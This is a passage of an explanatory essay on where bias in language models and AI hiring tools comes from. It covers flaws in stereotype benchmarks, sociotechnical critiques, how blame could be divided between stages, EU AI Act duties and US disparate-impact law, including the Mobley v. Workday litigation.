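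Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a link can't be ruled out. The applications also included clear evidence of merit, so a surname could add little information. In the dialect studies, the models received only a short text, and their associations did affect their decisions. An employer whose application forms contain little relevant information may get less reassuring results than those in Abdullah X.

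### Flaws in the stereotype tests

The tests behind many of these findings also have problems. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and two tests of pronouns. They found that such tests often lack a clear statement of what they measure and depend on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

Two sentence pairs that Yahia and colleagues quote show how this can happen. StereoSet treats "The chess player was asian" as the stereotype and "The chess player was Hispanic" as its opposite. A model might assign either sentence a higher probability because one word is more common or because only "Hispanic" is capitalised, and it is unclear what harm this would do. CrowS-Pairs contrasts "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. The sentence about old people resembles a well-known proverb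 about old dogs, so a model could assign it a higher probability without any general prejudice against old people.

The scoring is another problem, because a pair counts fully towards the bias score however slight the model's preference. A model that assigns every stereotyped sentence a probability 1 percent higher than its partner's gets the same score as one that assigns each a probability a hundred times higher. A stable score could therefore hide a large change in the strength of the preference. Yahia and colleagues measured strength in their patching experiments and found modest changes, but only in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

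Testing a model with questions avoids some of these faults but creates others. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, the multiple-choice test that GPT-4 had nearly passed, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. OLMo 2 1B and 7B also tended to choose particular letters regardless of the question. BBQ spreads stereotyped answers about evenly over the three letters, so a model that always answered "A" would appear unbiased.

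These flaws matter most when someone declares a model fair based on a single score, and less when researchers compare checkpoints on the same test, because the sentences don't change. Even then, a model's score could rise because it has learned more proverbs and common phrases.

### Small models, mostly in English

Most of the evidence comes from small models whose developers publish their data and checkpoints. The largest model Yahia and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters. Leading companies probably do far more post-training than these developers did, so later stages could contribute more to bias in commercial products.

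The evidence also comes mostly from English, and translating a test can change what it measures. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in an existing Spanish version of the association test, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender have similar embeddings, so the test partly measured grammar. After rewriting the test, they found no positive correlation between its scores and bias in detecting Spanish hate speech against women or migrants.

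Outside researchers can't test a leading company's checkpoints or repeat its training with one part changed. They can compare two released models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but these may differ in several ways. The companies could run the checkpoint tests themselves at modest cost if they have kept the checkpoints.

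## Can bias be assigned to a stage at all, and who answers for it?

Researchers can compare stages when they control all of them and change one at a time. But a finished product usually involves several companies, none of which controls the whole process. Some critics argue that dividing the process into stages hides the causes of bias that matter most. Legislators and courts still have to assign responsibility.

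### Bias without a stated harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in language technology. Many of the papers did not explain what was harmful about a system's behaviour, to whom, or why. Some gave the unfair allocation of jobs or resources as their reason for concern, but hardly any of these measured it.

A stage-by-stage account is hard to apply when a tool is reported only as "biased", because the harm determines which stage to examine. Suppose a hiring assistant's summaries call male engineers "brilliant" and female engineers "supportive", but it ranks the two equally. If the harm is the demeaning description, its developers should look at what the language model learned in training. If the harm is lost interviews, they should find out what recruiters do with the summaries, and they may discover that no one has lost an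 interview.

### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that computer scientists tend to analyze the technical system apart from the people and institutions that use it. It describes five traps that result.

Developers fall into the framing trap when they check fairness only inside that boundary. They might make a risk score fair in theory without asking how judges will respond to it, and in Kentucky the judges gradually went back to their old habits. The portability trap is reusing a system in a setting it wasn't designed for, which is tempting because programmers learn to value reusable code. The formalism trap is replacing a disputed idea such as fairness with a formula that may leave out things people care about, such as whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

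The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Once applicants know that software ranks résumés, for example, they start writing for the software, and those who can pay for advice gain an advantage. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical, when it may be better not to build the system.

A stage model that includes deployment can include portability and ripple effects. Framing is harder to assign to a stage, because people can test every part separately and still miss a fault that comes from the combination. Grok's antisemitic replies, for example, came from a model, its instructions and its audience together. Solutionism is also hard to place, because the decision to build a system comes before anyone collects data for it.

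### Origins before the data

In *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) accept the sources of bias that Shah, Hovy and their co-authors listed, but trace each one to social causes, including five centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia, and a technology industry with little diversity, accountability or interest in social context. They draw on Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019), which introduced the term "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce old inequities but are promoted as more objective than what came before.

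One of their examples is a recommendation system that uses ethnicity to predict what someone will like. Its designers assumed that members of an ethnic group share the same tastes, and a better sample would not correct that assumption. They also repeat Hovy and Prabhumoye's question of whether researchers would have built so much on n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) if English had not been their default language.

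When the makers of the health algorithm changed its label, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores fell by 84 percent, although American medicine was as unequal as before. Elsafoury and Abercrombie therefore go too far in concluding that the only way to fix bias in language technology is to address the social problems behind it, with the help of social scientists. But finding the algorithm's fault took the kind of knowledge they recommend, because somebody had to ask why equally sick Black patients cost less.

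A cause common to every system in a society also can't explain why one hiring tool is more biased than another, which a developer has to know to improve the worse one. The critics' argument about who defines the problem is stronger. An employer might describe its problem as having too many applications to read, which leads to ranking software, or as having too few good candidates apply from certain neighbourhoods, which may lead to no software at all.

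The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in 2021, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, that divides a system's life into three stages: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. In pre-design, people decide what a system is for and whether to build it, so a reviewer can object before there are any data to examine. The final version, published in 2022, also distinguishes systemic, human, and statistical or computational biases, each of which can occur throughout a system's life. The guidance is voluntary.

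### Categories that overlap

Suresh and Guttag concede that their seven sources of harm are "not mutually exclusive" and that the process is "naturally cyclic". In their factory example, the extra errors recorded at the strictly monitored site can lead managers to monitor it even more, so the problem is both a measurement fault and a feedback loop.

They defend the categories on practical grounds, arguing that each source is less confusing and easier to tackle when treated as distinct. This defence works as long as different sources need different remedies, as they did in the heart attack and hiring models, even if some harms have more than one source.

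### One applicant, several causes

In a hypothetical case, four parties contribute to a hiring tool. A developer sells a language model that gives lower ratings to writing in African American English (AAE). A data company supplies old job applications with ratings from managers, who also marked down speakers of AAE. A software firm uses these ratings to train the model to score applicants, and its product shows recruiters the top 20. The employer's recruiters look only at those 20 applicants.

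Suppose an applicant who writes in AAE deserves a score of 80, and the last person in the top 20 has 75. The language model's bias lowers the applicant's score by 3 points, and the managers' ratings lower it by another 3. The applicant scores 74, so nobody reads the application.

Correcting either the model or the ratings would have raised the applicant's score to 77, enough to reach the top 20. The recruiters could also have found the applicant by reading 30 applications instead of 20, if a score of 74 was in the top 30. Any one of these changes would have prevented the harm, so no single stage caused it. If each stage's share of the harm is the amount that correcting it would have prevented, each share is 100 percent and the three add up to 300 percent.

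Now suppose the model and the ratings each take 6 points off the applicant's score, leaving 68. Correcting one of them raises the score to only 74, so by the same test neither caused the harm, although together they clearly did. Steed and colleagues found a real case of this in their toxicity classifier, where pretraining and the later training data were each enough to introduce the bias.

One way to divide the blame is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the faults one at a time in every possible order and averages how much harm each one adds. If the recruiters' habits stay fixed, the model and the ratings each get half the blame in both versions of the example. With 3-point faults, the harm appears when the second fault is added, and with 6-point faults it appears when the first is added. Each fault comes first in half of the orders. A percentage for each stage would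 hide the fact that correcting one fault is enough in the 3-point version and useless in the 6-point version.

The stages remain useful for describing possible corrections. Each correction is a change that a particular company could make to a particular part of the system, and people can often test its effect.

### What each company can see and change

The table shows the usual division of knowledge and control for such a tool.

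| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | where the records came from, who is missing, who gave the ratings | coverage, labels, documentation |
| Model developer | training text, filters, annotators' guidelines, checkpoints | how the model is trained and refined |
| Application builder | its own training data and instructions, scores across many customers | the target measure, the cut-off, what recruiters see |
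| Employer | applicants, recruiters' choices, how recruits perform | settings, time for review, whether to use the tool |

The employer might notice that few speakers of AAE reach an interview, but it can't retrain the language model. The model's developer can, but it never sees the applicants and may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring. The builder is often best placed to test for bias, because it can submit pairs of applications that differ only in dialect and compare the scores, but it needs the employer to tell it whether recruiters read past the twentieth name.

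These roles can also shift. An employer that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose assistant is partly an application builder, even if it thinks of itself as a customer.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban.

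Article 10 requires providers to use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and to examine them for bias. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, so the article covers encoding as well as acquisition. A provider that used cost to represent medical need would have to state that assumption, and an inspector could then question it.

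Under Article 15, if a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, which is a weakness given how closely Wilson and colleagues' participants followed biased recommendations when they had little time.

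None of these duties applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system put on the market before its date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models.

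The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also addresses how knowledge is divided between companies. If a builder turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Suppliers of models, tools and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide. The list of supplies doesn't name datasets, so a builder that buys old job applications may have to negotiate to learn who rated them.

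The same regulation recognises that deployers can cause bias too. It lets them process sensitive data, such as racial origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Deployers don't have to use the permission, and they may not let other parties see the data. An employer could use applicants' ethnicity to discover that a tool was marking one group down, but could not send those records to the builder that has to fix the tool. The employer would have to describe the problem another way, perhaps with overall figures.

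### Disparate impact in American law

In the United States, responsibility for biased hiring software depends largely on older anti-discrimination laws, which recognise two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

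Disparate-impact claims matter more for AI because developers rarely intend a model to be prejudiced. But the federal government has moved away from pursuing them. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

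An executive order can't repeal a statute. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination, and individuals can still sue under it. But they have to sue without the commission's investigators, which is a serious handicap when the evidence is inside a company's software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading lawsuit of this kind is against Workday, which sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He said employers using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

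Workday argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program performs that function.

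Lin explained the limits of this rule with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also asked about a vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would have no intent to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor either, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

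The order allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Being aware of a harmful effect is not enough to prove intent. The judge had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the order held that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday is.

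In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she ruled in July that the group included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that issue for later.

The judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss a claim that Workday's software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she also let claims under California law proceed for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications,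 not at race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the software could still have a disparate impact. Mobley's résumé listed a degree from a historically Black college and his graduation in 1995, and a program could infer his race and approximate age from those details.

In its latest filings, from 10 November 2026, Workday argues that the applicants have too little in common to sue as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim.

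Much of this dispute is about whether the alleged bias comes from a component that all the employers shared. In 2024 Lin found a shared component plausible because so many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley. If the bias came mainly from each employer's settings or recruiters, the applicants would have to prove their cases separately, which few of them could afford.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This makes the number of rejections alone weaker evidence against the features. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the similarity doesn't show that the features made no difference. A better test would compare how often similar applicants of different ages succeed with and without each feature. Workday says the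 plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case don't include applicants' ages.

On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion to sue as a class and Workday's motion to break up the group that joined the age claim. She has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated against anyone.
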